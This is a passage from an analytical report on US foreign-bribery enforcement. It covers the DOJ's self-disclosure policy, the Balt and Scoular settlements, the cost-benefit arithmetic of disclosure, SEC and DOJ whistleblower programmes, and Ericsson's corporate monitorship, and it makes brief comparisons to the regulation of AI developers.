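The DOJ's Fraud Section, which handles FCPA cases, began a one-year pilot programme in April 2016. A company that reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem could get a fine up to 50% below the bottom of the sentencing guidelines range, and prosecutors would consider not charging it at all. In November 2017 the DOJ replaced the pilot with a permanent policy, which presumed that prosecutors would not charge such companies absent aggravating circumstances.

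The Justice Department revised its FCPA corporate enforcement policy in 2019 and again in 2023, when it dropped the FCPA from the title. The 2023 version, the *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, applied to all of the Criminal Division's corporate cases and to every FCPA case in the country.

In May 2025, while a presidential pause on new FCPA cases was in force, the Justice Department's Criminal Division replaced its presumption of declination with a commitment that it "will decline to prosecute" any company that met four conditions. It also set a 75% fine discount for companies that narrowly missed them.

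On 10 March 2026 the DOJ extended the policy, with some changes, to all corporate crime except antitrust, which has its own leniency programme. It replaced the separate policies of individual offices, including one that federal prosecutors in Manhattan had issued two weeks earlier. *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases* promised uniformity and predictability. Andrews, Lew and colleagues (2026) see the successive versions as an effort to make the benefits of disclosure more concrete and the risks of silence clearer.

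### The 2026 terms

The policy sorts companies into three tiers, which Paul Weiss (2026) quotes in detail:

- **Part I, declination.** The DOJ will not prosecute a company that voluntarily disclosed the misconduct, cooperated fully and put things right in good time, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its illegal gains, and the DOJ publishes the decision.
- **Part II, "near miss".** This tier is for a company that cooperated fully and put things right, but reported in good faith without meeting the test for voluntary disclosure, or had aggravating factors that call for a criminal settlement. It gets a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, with no outside monitor, and a fine between 50% and 75% below the bottom of the guideline range. Prosecutors can withhold the non-prosecution agreement if the aggravating circumstances are multiple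 or particularly egregious.
- **Part III, everyone else.** Prosecutors choose the form of the settlement, its length and the fine. The reduction cannot exceed 50%.

Aggravating circumstances include the seriousness of the offence, how widespread it was in the company, the harm it caused and earlier criminal settlements for similar conduct. The 2025 text counted only settlements from the previous five years, but under the 2026 text older ones can also count. Prosecutors may still decline a case with aggravating circumstances if the company's disclosure, cooperation and remediation outweigh them.

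A report counts as voluntary only if it meets five conditions, according to Bracewell's *Horseshoes, Hand Grenades, and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026). The company must report in good faith to the right part of the DOJ. The DOJ must not already know about the misconduct, and the company must have had no existing duty to disclose the misconduct to the DOJ. The report must come before any imminent threat of exposure or investigation, and reasonably soon after the company learns of the misconduct. The company has to prove that it reported promptly, though a separate rule allows some leeway after an internal whistleblower's complaint.

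If an AI scheme copied the condition about existing duties, developers could not earn a declination by reporting incidents that a statute already required them to report to the DOJ. On the policy's wording, a duty to report to another agency would not rule out a declination.

The cooperation terms focus on evidence abroad. In the May 2025 text, the Justice Department required a company to name everyone involved, however senior, and to attribute each fact to its source. The company must hand over documents held overseas, explain where it found them and who kept them, and translate them on request. It must also make employees in other countries available for interview where possible. A company that says foreign law forbids any of this must prove it and suggest a lawful alternative. It does not have to waive attorney-client privilege. Covington (2026) notes that the department now also expects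 companies to produce outside agents for interview, which may be hard when the agent is an independent consultant in another country with no reason to help.

The policy binds only criminal prosecutors. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement And Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) notes that the SEC need not follow it, so a listed company that receives a declination from the DOJ can still face a civil case. A company that reports only to the SEC will not usually qualify for a declination.

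The first near-miss agreement came in October 2026, in a sanctions case. Employees of the Russian subsidiary of Extreme Networks, an American network equipment company, had sold its products to a missile manufacturer under another customer's name. The company reported the sales only when a news story was about to appear, which was too late for Part I. It still got a 50% reduction and no monitor. It was fined $487,860.92 and forfeited the same amount in proceeds, according to the National Law Review's *Sanctions Due Diligence Failures Lead to OFAC Settlement* (2026). Ballard Spahr's *DOJ Announces First ‘Near Miss’ Non-Prosecution Agreement Under Its Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) gives the agreement's term as three years, although the policy provides for less than three.

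### Balt and Scoular

The DOJ settled two FCPA cases against companies under the new policy between March and July 2026, and only one of the companies had voluntarily disclosed its conduct.

Balt is a French company that makes coils for blocking off damaged blood vessels. Between about 2017 and 2023 it paid more than $600,000 in bribes to a doctor with a senior post at a state-owned French hospital, which then bought Balt's devices. The money went through a consultant in Belgium, under sham contracts and fake invoices. The scheme brought Balt about $1.68 million in revenue and about $1.21 million in profit. Cadwalader takes these figures from the DOJ's declination letter.

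Balt discovered the payments in an internal investigation and reported them to the Justice Department before the investigation was finished. On 19 March 2026, nine days after the new policy appeared, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it would not prosecute. Balt gave up about $1.2 million and paid no American fine. It settled with French prosecutors on the same day, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that the French agreement also covered payments to a doctor at a private hospital, which the FCPA's bribery ban does not cover.

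Balt lost money overall, because it lost the bribes as well as the profit and also paid for the investigation. The $1.21 million profit figure cannot have deducted the bribes, since revenue less the bribes would have been under $1.1 million.

Scoular, a grain and animal feed company in Omaha, Nebraska, shipped corn to Mexico by train. Around 2013, Mexican inspectors began checking the trains more strictly for soil, and a failed inspection could lead to fumigation and delay fees. Carlos Leopoldo Alvelais, a customs broker from El Paso, offered Scoular a procedure that would remove the "risk of adverse determinations from Mexican inspectors". Soon after visiting the company's office in Kansas, he began bribing inspectors and billing Scoular about $2,000 a train for "reinspection". Scoular employees later extended the arrangement to two more brokers.

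Compliance Podcast Network's *The Scoular DPA* reports the company's admission that between about 2015 and 2019 it authorised $414,351 in bribes and avoided $6,513,014 in costs, more than $15 for each dollar of bribes. People inside the company raised concerns in 2019. Scoular changed its practices and stopped dealing directly with the brokers, but it did not make a qualifying report to the DOJ. Paul Weiss notes that the public record does not show how prosecutors found out about the bribes.

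In July 2026 Scoular signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, agreeing to pay a $9,769,521 penalty and forfeit $414,351, the amount of the bribes. According to the Justice Department's *Agricultural Company to Pay Over $10M to Resolve Foreign Bribery Case*, Scoular received 25% off the bottom of the applicable guideline range for cooperation and remediation, but no credit for disclosure. The discount was half of what Part III allows. Prosecutors had noted "certain deficiencies in the early part of the investigation" and also weighed the fact that some of the bribes had, without Scoular's knowledge, benefited people linked to a drug cartel. Miller & Chevalier's *Crossing Borders* (2026) reports that Scoular has no monitor but must report on its own compliance.

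Scoular's $9,769,521 penalty after a 25% reduction implies a starting point of $13,026,028, exactly twice the $6,513,014 it gained. As Compliance Podcast Network explains from a footnote in the DPA, the guideline formula produced a higher minimum, but the law caps the fine at twice the gain, and the cap replaces the guideline minimum when it is lower. The 25% discount is therefore accurate on the DOJ's terms, but Scoular paid less than 75% of what the formula alone would have produced.

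If prosecutors had used the same starting point in a near-miss agreement, a reduction of 50% to 75% would have left a fine of $3.3 million to $6.5 million. Extreme Networks' fine fits this method, since a 50% reduction from twice the proceeds equals the proceeds. Full disclosure might have saved Scoular the whole fine, but the scheme lasted for years, used three brokers and involved a senior manager, and prosecutors could have treated those facts as aggravating.

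### When disclosure pays

A company that has found a bribe can compare what it will pay if it reports with what it will pay if it stays silent and someone finds out. It should disclose, on purely financial grounds, if

*D* < *p* × *C*

where *D* is the total cost of disclosing, *C* is the total cost of being caught, and *p* is the probability of being caught if it says nothing. Dividing *D* by *C* gives the break-even probability. If the company thinks its chance of being caught is lower than that, silence is cheaper.

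Suppose, for example, that Scoular was sure of a declination if it reported and would have received the same DPA if prosecutors caught it. Suppose too that the investigation would cost the same either way, and that the company would spend nothing if it went undetected. Being caught would then cost it $10.2 million plus the investigation.

The cost of a declination is harder to estimate. The policy requires a company to give up its gains, but Scoular's gain was money it avoided spending. In the deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors took only the $414,351. If they had asked for the avoided costs in a declination, Scoular would have paid $6.5 million.

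| Cost of the investigation | Break-even chance of being caught, if Scoular gives up $414,351 | Break-even chance, if it gives up $6.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 64% |
| $5 million | 36% | 76% |
| $62 million | 86% | 95% |

The $5 million is an assumption. The $62 million comes from Steptoe, which cites Stanford Law School's database of FCPA cases, where the average publicly disclosed investigation lasts about 39 months and costs nearly $1.6 million a month. These disclosed investigations probably include many large, multi-country cases, so a company like Scoular might well spend much less.

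Steptoe argues that the DOJ describes the rewards of disclosure in detail but largely leaves out the cost of earning them and the probability that it would have discovered the conduct anyway. The calculation supports this criticism, since a company that thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught would disclose in only one of the six cases, where the investigation is free and the company gives up almost nothing. The policy reduces *D* and preserves a high *C*, but it has little effect on *p*, which has historically been low for foreign bribery. For Balt, a fine of twice its gain, less Scoular's 25% reduction, would have been about $1.8 million, and a multinational investigation could easily cost more.

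The criticism is weaker when a company has to investigate whether or not it discloses. This is often the case, because a company cannot stop bribes or correct its accounts until it knows what happened. Only the extra expense of satisfying prosecutors should then count as a cost of disclosure. The fine is also often the smaller part of *C*. If Scoular had stood to lose $100 million in government contracts, its break-even probability would have been about 5%, given a $5 million investigation and a $414,351 forfeiture. A defence contractor and a private grain company can therefore reasonably reach opposite decisions under the same policy.

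Steptoe is also paid to advise companies on this choice, so it has some reason to present it as difficult, but it does not recommend silence. It expects AI tools to raise the probability of detection, since they can translate documents and match payments to contracts across countries far more cheaply than human investigators can. The relevant *p* is the chance of being caught at any time while prosecutors can still bring the case, so a company that estimates it from today's detection methods may set it too low.

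The DOJ also tries to raise *p*, the chance of detection, by other means, such as paying informants. The policy's timing rules press companies to disclose early, because a company that waits until detection looks likely has probably lost its chance of a declination. The near-miss tier weakens that pressure. Extreme Networks waited until a news story was coming and still got a 50% reduction in its fine. On Scoular's figures, a company that waited the same way would risk a fine of $3.3 million to $6.5 million, but would pay nothing if the story never came.

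Disclosing companies cannot be certain of the reward either. With a $5 million investigation and the $414,351 forfeiture, a company's break-even probability would rise from 36% to between 57% and 79% if it expected a near-miss agreement instead of a declination. The phone company TIGO Guatemala paid monthly cash bribes to members of Guatemala's congress. Its parent, Millicom, voluntarily disclosed information, but the subsidiary still received a two-year DPA and had to pay about $118 million after a 50% reduction, as Parker Poe (2026) reports.

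The table also points to a conflict between two aims of the policy, deterring bribery and encouraging disclosure. If a declination had cost Scoular only $414,351, the company could have disclosed the bribes and kept about $5.7 million of its savings after paying for them. Other companies would have had a reason to bribe first and report later. Making Scoular repay all $6.5 million would remove that profit, but disclosure would then make financial sense only if the company thought it was more likely than not to be caught.

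### How many cases begin with a confession

About 41% of the companies in Stanford's database reported themselves, according to Steptoe. Gibson Dunn found that only one of the DOJ's seven FCPA non-prosecution and deferred prosecution agreements in 2019 followed a voluntary disclosure. The two figures are compatible because companies that disclose are more likely to get a declination, which the 2019 count leaves out, and because a company can "self-report" without passing the DOJ's strict test for voluntary disclosure.

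The DOJ has acknowledged that it depends on self-reporting. When FCPA cases fell in 2015, a spokesperson partly blamed a slowdown in self-reporting. The self-disclosure pilot program began the following year. The announcements are not enough to determine how much the policy has increased reporting, because prosecutors were also changing their priorities at the same time.

Both percentages leave out companies that found bribes and did not report them, and nobody knows how many there are. If most companies that find bribes don't report them, a high share of self-reported cases would suggest that prosecutors discover few bribes on their own.

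### Objections to settling

The first objection is that companies pay too little. Haugh and McCartney (2024) analysed more than ten years of FCPA non-prosecution and deferred prosecution agreements. Penalties were consistently below the low end of the guideline range, and sometimes below what the company had gained. The culpability score, which sets the guidelines' multiplier according to the company's degree of blame, had no statistically significant effect on the penalty. This last finding weakens the DOJ's claim that its penalties are predictable, since the advertised discounts apply to a number that seems to reflect blame poorly.

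Scoular's penalty was substantial, at one and a half times its gain. The scheme saved the company about $6.1 million after bribes, and the company paid $10.2 million when caught. But leaving aside legal costs and damage to its reputation, a company facing those sums would expect to profit from bribery unless its chance of being caught was above 60%. Defenders of the policy can reply that a larger fine would do little to deter bribery if it led fewer companies to come forward, because prosecutors would then have fewer cases.

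Critics also complain that shareholders pay the fine while the people who arranged the bribes go free. The DOJ put individual accountability first in a 2022 memorandum on corporate crime, and its policy makes naming those responsible a condition of leniency. This seems to have worked in Balt's case. A grand jury indicted David Ferrera, an executive at the American subsidiary, and Marc Tilman, the Belgian consultant, two weeks before the company's declination. Both are presumed innocent. The only person the DOJ named as a defendant in Scoular's case was the broker, Alvelais, who pleaded guilty and received 18 months in prison. The DPA places a Scoular sales employee and a senior manager at the centre of the scheme, but the DOJ announced no charges against either.

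Employees complain instead that the company can win leniency by giving them up. A manager may lose his job if he refuses to answer his employer's lawyers, and if he does answer, they may pass what he says to prosecutors. In 2019 a federal judge in New York found that the government had in effect outsourced an investigation of interest-rate rigging to Deutsche Bank's lawyers, and she treated a trader's interviews with them as compelled statements. She still let his conviction stand because she found that prosecutors had not used what he said. An appeals court overturned it in 2022 for insufficient evidence. The DOJ's 2025 policy says that prosecutors may ask a company to delay an interview but will not direct its investigation. A request can be hard to distinguish from a direction when the company's reward depends on how well it satisfies the same prosecutors.

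The last objection is that settlements leave the law untested. In 2010 Mike Koehler, who wrote the history of the Act's passage, called the result a "façade" of enforcement, because companies accept legal theories that prosecutors might not be able to defend in court. One example is the disputed theory that e-mails and dollar transfers can give the United States jurisdiction over foreign companies. Other companies then treat the settlements as a guide to the law, although no judge has endorsed them.

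Prosecutors can answer that courts do test the Act, mostly in cases against individuals, who face prison and so have more reason than companies to fight the charges. *Kay*, *Hoskins* and *Rafoi* were all prosecutions of individuals, and the government lost in *Hoskins*. But such cases cannot settle questions that arise only for companies, such as when a parent controls a subsidiary closely enough to be liable for its bribes.

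Judges have little say over the settlements. In *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a judge could not reject a DPA for being too lenient, because the decision to charge belongs to the executive branch. The 2026 policy requires prosecutors to explain in each agreement why a company earned its cooperation credit, which may make the discounts easier to compare, but it does not give anyone outside the DOJ the power to overrule them. No American judge had to consider whether the Act applied to Balt, a French company that had bribed a French doctor, because the DOJ never charged it.

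## Whistleblowers and their rewards

A company that keeps quiet about a bribe takes the risk that someone else will report it. An accountant at a foreign subsidiary may notice a sham consulting contract years before any investigator does, and since 2010 the US government has offered to pay such people for information.

### How the SEC programme works

Congress created the SEC's programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. It applies to violations of the securities laws, including bribery and false accounting by issuers. A claim goes through these steps:

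1. A person sends the SEC a written tip. Someone with a lawyer can stay anonymous until the SEC is ready to pay.
2. The tip must be voluntary, which means that the person comes forward before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the subject. It must also contain original information, drawn from the person's own knowledge or analysis and new to the SEC.
3. The tip must lead to a successful SEC case with sanctions above $1 million, either by prompting an investigation or by contributing significantly to an existing one.
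4. The SEC posts a notice of the case, and the person has 90 days to claim. Staff make a preliminary decision and the commissioners a final one. A rejected claimant can appeal to a federal court.
5. A successful claimant receives 10% to 30% of the money the authorities collect, including money from related criminal cases.

Suppose a listed company pays the SEC $8 million and the DOJ $6 million over the same bribes. The whistleblower's share would be between $1.4 million (10%) and $4.2 million (30%). When the maximum award is $5 million or less, the SEC presumes that it will pay the full 30%, unless the whistleblower took part in the wrongdoing, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's own reporting system. The money comes from a fund financed by violators' penalties.

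The percentage applies to the money the government collects, not the amount it wins. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and saved investigators a great deal of time, but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected anything.

The timing of a tip to the SEC also affects whether the tipster gets an award. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a man who had tipped off a journalist about possible foreign bribery. He took the same information to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way (Corso, 2026, *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*).

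A claimant does not have to be American or live in the United States. Compliance Week counted at least 13 SEC awards to overseas whistleblowers by July 2019. The agency may raise the award percentage when part of the violation took place abroad, since its staff would find such a case harder to detect or prove without help.

The whistleblower rules exclude employees of a foreign government or its "instrumentality" from rewards. The FCPA uses the same word to cover state-owned companies. If it has the same meaning here, a clerk at a state oil company who sees a contractor bribe his boss cannot claim a reward, though he may be the best witness.

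### Tips and awards since 2023

The SEC's financial year ends on 30 September. These figures come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*:

| Year | Tips | Awards | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 |

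The tip totals are a poor guide to how many people come forward, because two individuals sent about 12,000 of the tips in 2025 and more than 14,000 in 2024. Without their tips, the total rose from under 10,000 in 2024 to about 15,000 in 2025, a much steeper increase than the table shows.

Few of the tips the SEC receives concern foreign bribery. It counted roughly 200 to 260 a year from 2016 to 2021, or about 2% of the total by 2021. Its 2025 report lists only the four most common categories, the smallest of which is cryptocurrency at 7%, so bribery made up no more than that. Whistleblowers choose the category, and some may file bribery tips under corporate disclosures and financials, which made up 11% that year.

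The 2025 report does not give a total for tips from abroad either. Most tips came from within the United States. Among other countries, Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China supplied the most.

The largest award the SEC has announced, $279 million in May 2023, made up nearly half of the 2023 total. According to the Wall Street Journal, it went to someone who had reported foreign bribery. The newspaper linked it to the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, which had paid American authorities about $1.06 billion in 2019. The SEC does not identify the cases behind its awards, because doing so could expose the whistleblower, but the award is about 26% of Ericsson's payment, which fits the formula.

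Some of the fall since 2023 therefore reflects the lack of another award as large as the one in the Ericsson case. But the SEC has also become less generous. In 2025 it made awards to 48 people and rejected 275. It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the 2026 financial year, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* in Whistleblower Network News, a site that campaigns for whistleblowers. Awards recovered later in the year, when 65 people shared the $158 million.

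The fund still held $318.5 million at the end of the 2025 financial year, so a shortage of money does not explain the drop. The number of cases is a bigger concern for future claimants. Awards are a share of sanctions and often come several years after a tip, so the small caseload of 2026 will hold down awards later in the decade. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) cites research showing that less than 7% of the SEC's 235 stand-alone cases that year were against public companies and their subsidiaries. That is at most 16 cases, and only some of them can have involved bribery or false books.

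### Rewards without protection

The Dodd-Frank Act also forbids employers to retaliate against whistleblowers. An employee fired for reporting can sue in federal court to get his job back and recover double his lost pay. Two rulings have greatly weakened this protection for people who work abroad.

Liu Meng-Lin, a citizen and resident of Taiwan, was a compliance officer at the Chinese subsidiary of Siemens, a German engineering company then listed on the New York Stock Exchange. He said he discovered Siemens employees making improper payments to officials in China and North Korea to sell medical equipment. He reported this inside the company, including to a senior executive in Shanghai. By his account, Siemens then reduced his authority, demoted him and fired him. He went to the SEC two months after the firing and sued Siemens in New York.

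In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG*, the Second Circuit rejected Liu's retaliation claim (Lynch, 2014). The court relied on the presumption against extraterritoriality because nothing in the anti-retaliation provision suggests that Congress meant it to apply abroad, and the words "no employer" were too general to show that intention. Liu argued that Siemens had accepted American securities law by listing its shares in New York, but the court held that a listing alone was not enough.

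Liu also pointed out that the SEC's reward rules clearly allow for foreign claimants. Orrick's *Second Circuit Holds Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* (2014) quotes the court's answer that, even if the rewards extend abroad, the protection need not. This distinction makes some practical sense, because the United States can reward a person in Taiwan just by sending him money, whereas protecting his job would require an American judge to tell a Chinese company whom to employ in China.

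The outcome is still odd given the FCPA's reach. The SEC could have punished Siemens for the payments Liu reported because of the company's U.S. listing, but a court could not protect him from retaliation for reporting them.

The Supreme Court added a condition in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a data centre company, had reported suspected securities violations to senior management, and the company fired him before he told the SEC. The justices ruled unanimously that he was not a "whistleblower" under the Dodd-Frank Act, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC.

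The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report misconduct only to their managers, but they must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), a federal appeals court in Boston held that the act did not cover an Argentine who worked for the company's Latin American subsidiaries.

Suppose an accountant at a foreign subsidiary of an American listed company, a local citizen, sees a $500,000 bribe recorded as engineering advice. He can claim a reward if his tip leads to a large enough case. If he tells only his manager and the company fires him, *Digital Realty* rules out a Dodd-Frank retaliation claim. If he tells the SEC before he is fired, he meets that condition but still has to distinguish his case from *Liu*. His argument is stronger than Liu's if someone at the American headquarters ordered his dismissal, because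 Lynch declined to define how much of a case must take place in the United States. Otherwise he must rely on local employment law, which may protect him well in France but hardly at all in a country whose ministers took the bribe.

An American posted to the same office may not have much more protection. Khaled Asadi, a US citizen based in Jordan for General Electric's energy business, had raised concerns that the company hired a woman to win favour with an Iraqi official. After General Electric dismissed him, a federal judge in Texas ruled in 2012 that the Dodd-Frank protection did not extend abroad. The appeals court upheld the result because he had not reported to the SEC, a requirement the Supreme Court later adopted.

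Congress did expressly apply one criminal statute to conduct overseas. Section 1513 of Title 18 makes it a crime to interfere with a person's job in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. But only prosecutors can use it, and they seldom do. A law to protect AI developers' staff would not cover employees overseas unless legislators wrote them into its text.

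### The Justice Department's pilot

The SEC programme does not cover most bribery by private companies, because the SEC cannot bring cases against them. In August 2024 the DOJ's Criminal Division began a three-year pilot to fill such gaps. The pilot has covered foreign bribery from the start, and in May 2025 the DOJ extended it to other subjects, including customs fraud, sanctions violations and companies' dealings with cartels.

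The *Department of Justice Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* (2024) offers less generous terms than the SEC's program. A whistleblower can receive up to 30% of the first $100 million that the government gains through forfeiture, after costs, and up to 5% of the next $400 million, so no award can exceed $50 million. The DOJ compensates individual victims first. It alone decides whether to pay a whistleblower, and nobody can appeal. Anyone who meaningfully took part in the crime gets nothing, whereas the SEC may reduce the award instead. This is a serious limit in bribery cases, because the people who know most have often helped to arrange the payment.

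The DOJ also pays only if the forfeiture exceeds $1 million, and the criminal fine does not count towards that threshold. Scoular, the grain company whose brokers bribed Mexican inspectors, paid a $9.8 million fine but forfeited only $414,351. An employee who had reported the bribery under the pilot would have received nothing. A separate programme for antitrust crimes, which the DOJ runs with the postal service, pays 15% to 30% of the fine. On those terms, the employee could have received up to $2.9 million.

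A reward based on forfeiture would suit AI safety rules even less well, because a developer that skips a required test before a training run may have no illegal profit for the government to take.

Until July 2026, the DOJ denied whistleblower awards to anyone who could have claimed from another programme, even if that programme never paid. It now excludes only people who receive an award from another programme, according to Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program’s Bar on “Other Program” Claimants*. An employee of a listed company now has good reason to report a bribe to both the DOJ and the SEC.

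The DOJ had received more than 200 tips by October 2024, according to Whistleblower Network News. The total was over 1,000 by 12 December 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Snitch Online*, which summarises an official notice. These totals cover all subjects, not just bribery. At the notice's rate of 30 to 60 submissions a week, the DOJ would have received at least 2,000 over 16 months, so either the pace has risen or many submissions are duplicates.

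The Justice Department's whistleblower pilot program had paid no awards by March 2026, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Pays First $1 Million Award Under New Antitrust Whistleblower Program* (2026). That is unsurprising, since awards can't be made until a forfeiture is complete. But in October 2026, more than two years after the launch, the department's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* web page still listed the claim forms as "available soon".

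The Justice Department seems to recognise that delay discourages whistleblowers. Later that month it announced payments of $10,000 to $30,000 for tips that lead to criminal charges, with a possible larger award later (Justice Department, 2026). The scheme covers health care offences and fraud on government programmes, but not foreign bribery.

### The 120-day rule

An employee's tip to prosecutors could easily have spoiled a company's chance of leniency. The law firm Perkins Coie points out that the company's own report would no longer have counted as voluntary, so the company might have waited to see whether prosecutors took any interest.

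The DOJ therefore made an exception when it launched the pilot. A company that receives an internal whistleblower's report can still qualify for a declination if it discloses the matter within 120 days, even if the employee reached the DOJ first. The company must also report before the DOJ contacts it, so a company that has not reported when prosecutors call on day 40 can no longer use the exception.

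An employee who reports inside the company also has 120 days to go to the DOJ and keep the date of the internal report, so nobody who tips off prosecutors in the meantime can get ahead of him. If the company passes on what he found, he gets credit for that too. Reporting internally may also raise the percentage he is awarded. The same information can therefore earn the employee a reward and the company a declination.

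The rule works differently for compliance and audit staff, who generally cannot claim a reward for what they learn in their jobs. They become eligible 120 days after telling the company's senior lawyers, compliance chief or audit committee, or their own supervisor. If the company does not act on a compliance officer's warning, the officer therefore gains a financial reason to go to prosecutors just as the company's grace period ends.

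An internal complaint also changes how likely a company thinks it is to be caught. Scoular's managers may have thought the risk was low until people inside the company raised concerns in 2019, before the pilot existed. If those people had raised them today, each would have had 120 days to secure a place in line for an award, and managers would have seen much more risk in staying silent. Scoular's forfeiture would have been too small for an award, but employees deciding whether to report would not have known that.

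### Evidence on detection and internal reporting

Nobody outside the agencies knows how many FCPA cases began with a paid tip, so the evidence that rewards are effective comes mainly from other kinds of misconduct.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower could claim a share of what the government recovered, and 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, such as its staff being able to recognise a false bill more easily, but a gap this large is hard to explain without the rewards. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that the Dodd-Frank programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% in companies it newly exposed to paid whistleblowers.

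The DOJ's antitrust programme, a more recent test, began in July 2025 and made its first award, of $1 million, the following January. According to Mondaq's *Special Delivery*, the official in charge said that the programme had a "massive effect" on the number of cases and that a criminal antitrust case without a whistleblower was "becoming a rarity". He was promoting his own programme after only six months, and many people who know about a price-fixing ring work in the United States, where the law protects them better than it would abroad. Still, the quick response suggests that employees notice rewards when the government pays them promptly.

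More tips do not necessarily mean more detection. Lawyers for whistleblowers say AI is causing a surge in tips, some of which may lead to "compelling" cases, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026). Investigators have to sort through the rest, as they already do with thousands of submissions from two people.

While the SEC was drafting its whistleblower rules, companies objected that employees would skip the compliance office and go straight to the government to collect a reward. That would be a loss, because a company can stop a bribe faster than the SEC can. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that companies with more internal reports later paid less in government fines, which suggests that managers act on at least some of those reports.

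The SEC's figures do not support the companies' fear that rewards lead employees to bypass them. In several annual reports, the SEC found that about 80% of the award recipients who worked for the company had first raised the matter internally or believed that their managers already knew. These recipients are not typical, since the SEC can pay more to people who report internally, and many of them came forward before *Digital Realty*. Since that 2018 ruling, employees who report only to their company have had no protection under the Dodd-Frank Act, which gives them a reason besides money to contact the SEC first. If employees now bypass their companies more often, the ruling is at least as likely a cause as the rewards.

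## Corporate monitors

As a condition of some settlements, the DOJ requires the company to hire a corporate monitor, an outside expert who tests its compliance for about three years and reports to the authorities. The monitor is often a former prosecutor. Prosecutors need to know whether the company has changed, which is hard to check from Washington when its staff work in dozens of countries. Some AI developers have invited in outside evaluators, but a company under such a settlement must accept a monitor and cannot dismiss the monitor on its own.

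### From settlement to certification

The telecoms company Ericsson went through the whole process between 2019 and 2024. In December 2019 it admitted bribing senior officials in Djibouti and breaking the accounting rules there and in China, Vietnam, Indonesia and Kuwait. It agreed to a criminal penalty of $520,650,432 and paid the SEC $539,920,000 in profits and interest. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Telefonaktiebolaget LM Ericsson Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019) sets out the terms of the monitorship, which prosecutors wanted because Ericsson had not yet fully introduced or tested its new compliance programme.

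Ericsson had to propose three candidates and rank them. Candidates certified that they had no ties to the company and had not worked for it in the previous two years. Ericsson promised not to hire the monitor or the monitor's firm for at least two years afterwards. The DOJ could pick any of the three or ask for new names. Both sides aimed to finish within 60 days, but Ericsson did not engage Andreas Pohlmann, of the advisory firm Pohlmann & Company, until 2 June 2020 (Ericsson 2020). The three-year term ran from that day, so the delay also pushed back the end of the agreement.

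The agreement set a deadline for each later step. If everyone had used all the time allowed, the schedule would have looked like this:

| Step | Days after the monitor's appointment |
|---|---|
| Draft work plan | 60 |
| Start of first review | 120 |
| First report | 300 |
| First follow-up report | 600 |
| Second follow-up report | 840 |
| Final report and certification | about 1,020 |

The monitor's work plan lists what he intends to do and which documents he wants. The company and the prosecutors comment on it, and the prosecutors settle any dispute. Because he could not cover every market in a company with about 100,000 employees, the monitor chooses which ones to examine by risk, considering factors such as the countries involved, the use of agents, and how often staff need licences or customs clearance from officials. He visits sample sites to see how employees approve and record payments,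 and he interviews staff. He can also rely on the company's own auditors if he trusts their work.

The monitor sends each report, with recommendations, to the company's board and to prosecutors. Ericsson had 180 days to adopt the recommendations in the first report. It could object within 60 days that a recommendation was unlawful, impractical or too expensive, but it then had to propose another way to achieve the same aim. If Ericsson and the monitor still disagreed, the company had to consult the DOJ, which could count a refusal to adopt the recommendation against it when deciding whether it had kept its agreement with the department.

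At the end, the monitor certifies whether the compliance programme is "reasonably designed and implemented" to prevent and detect bribery.

### The limits of a monitor's powers

Ericsson had to give its monitor access to any records, premises and employees he reasonably requested, in every country, as far as local privacy and national security laws allowed. It promised only its best efforts to provide access to former employees, agents and consultants. This is a serious gap, because companies usually pay bribes through agents and consultants. A monitor has no power to subpoena or search, so he cannot force an agent in Djibouti to talk.

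The company could also withhold documents covered by attorney-client privilege. If the monitor objected, the company had to describe the material in general terms to him and the DOJ, and give its legal reason for withholding it.

The agreement let the monitor study the old bribes to understand what had gone wrong, but it also required him to rely as far as possible on what the company gave him and barred him from conducting his own inquiry.

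If Ericsson's monitor found signs of new bribes or false accounts, he normally had to tell the company's general counsel, compliance chief or audit committee, and he could also tell the DOJ. If senior managers seemed to be involved, he was supposed to go straight to the DOJ. Once he believed that a violation had occurred, he had to tell the DOJ and no one else, and the DOJ then decided with him whether to inform the company. He might therefore have had to withhold his most important findings from Ericsson, which was paying him.

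Some monitors have had more authority. Under a 2005 agreement over securities fraud, the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb had to take any step its monitor thought necessary to comply.

### Ericsson's breach

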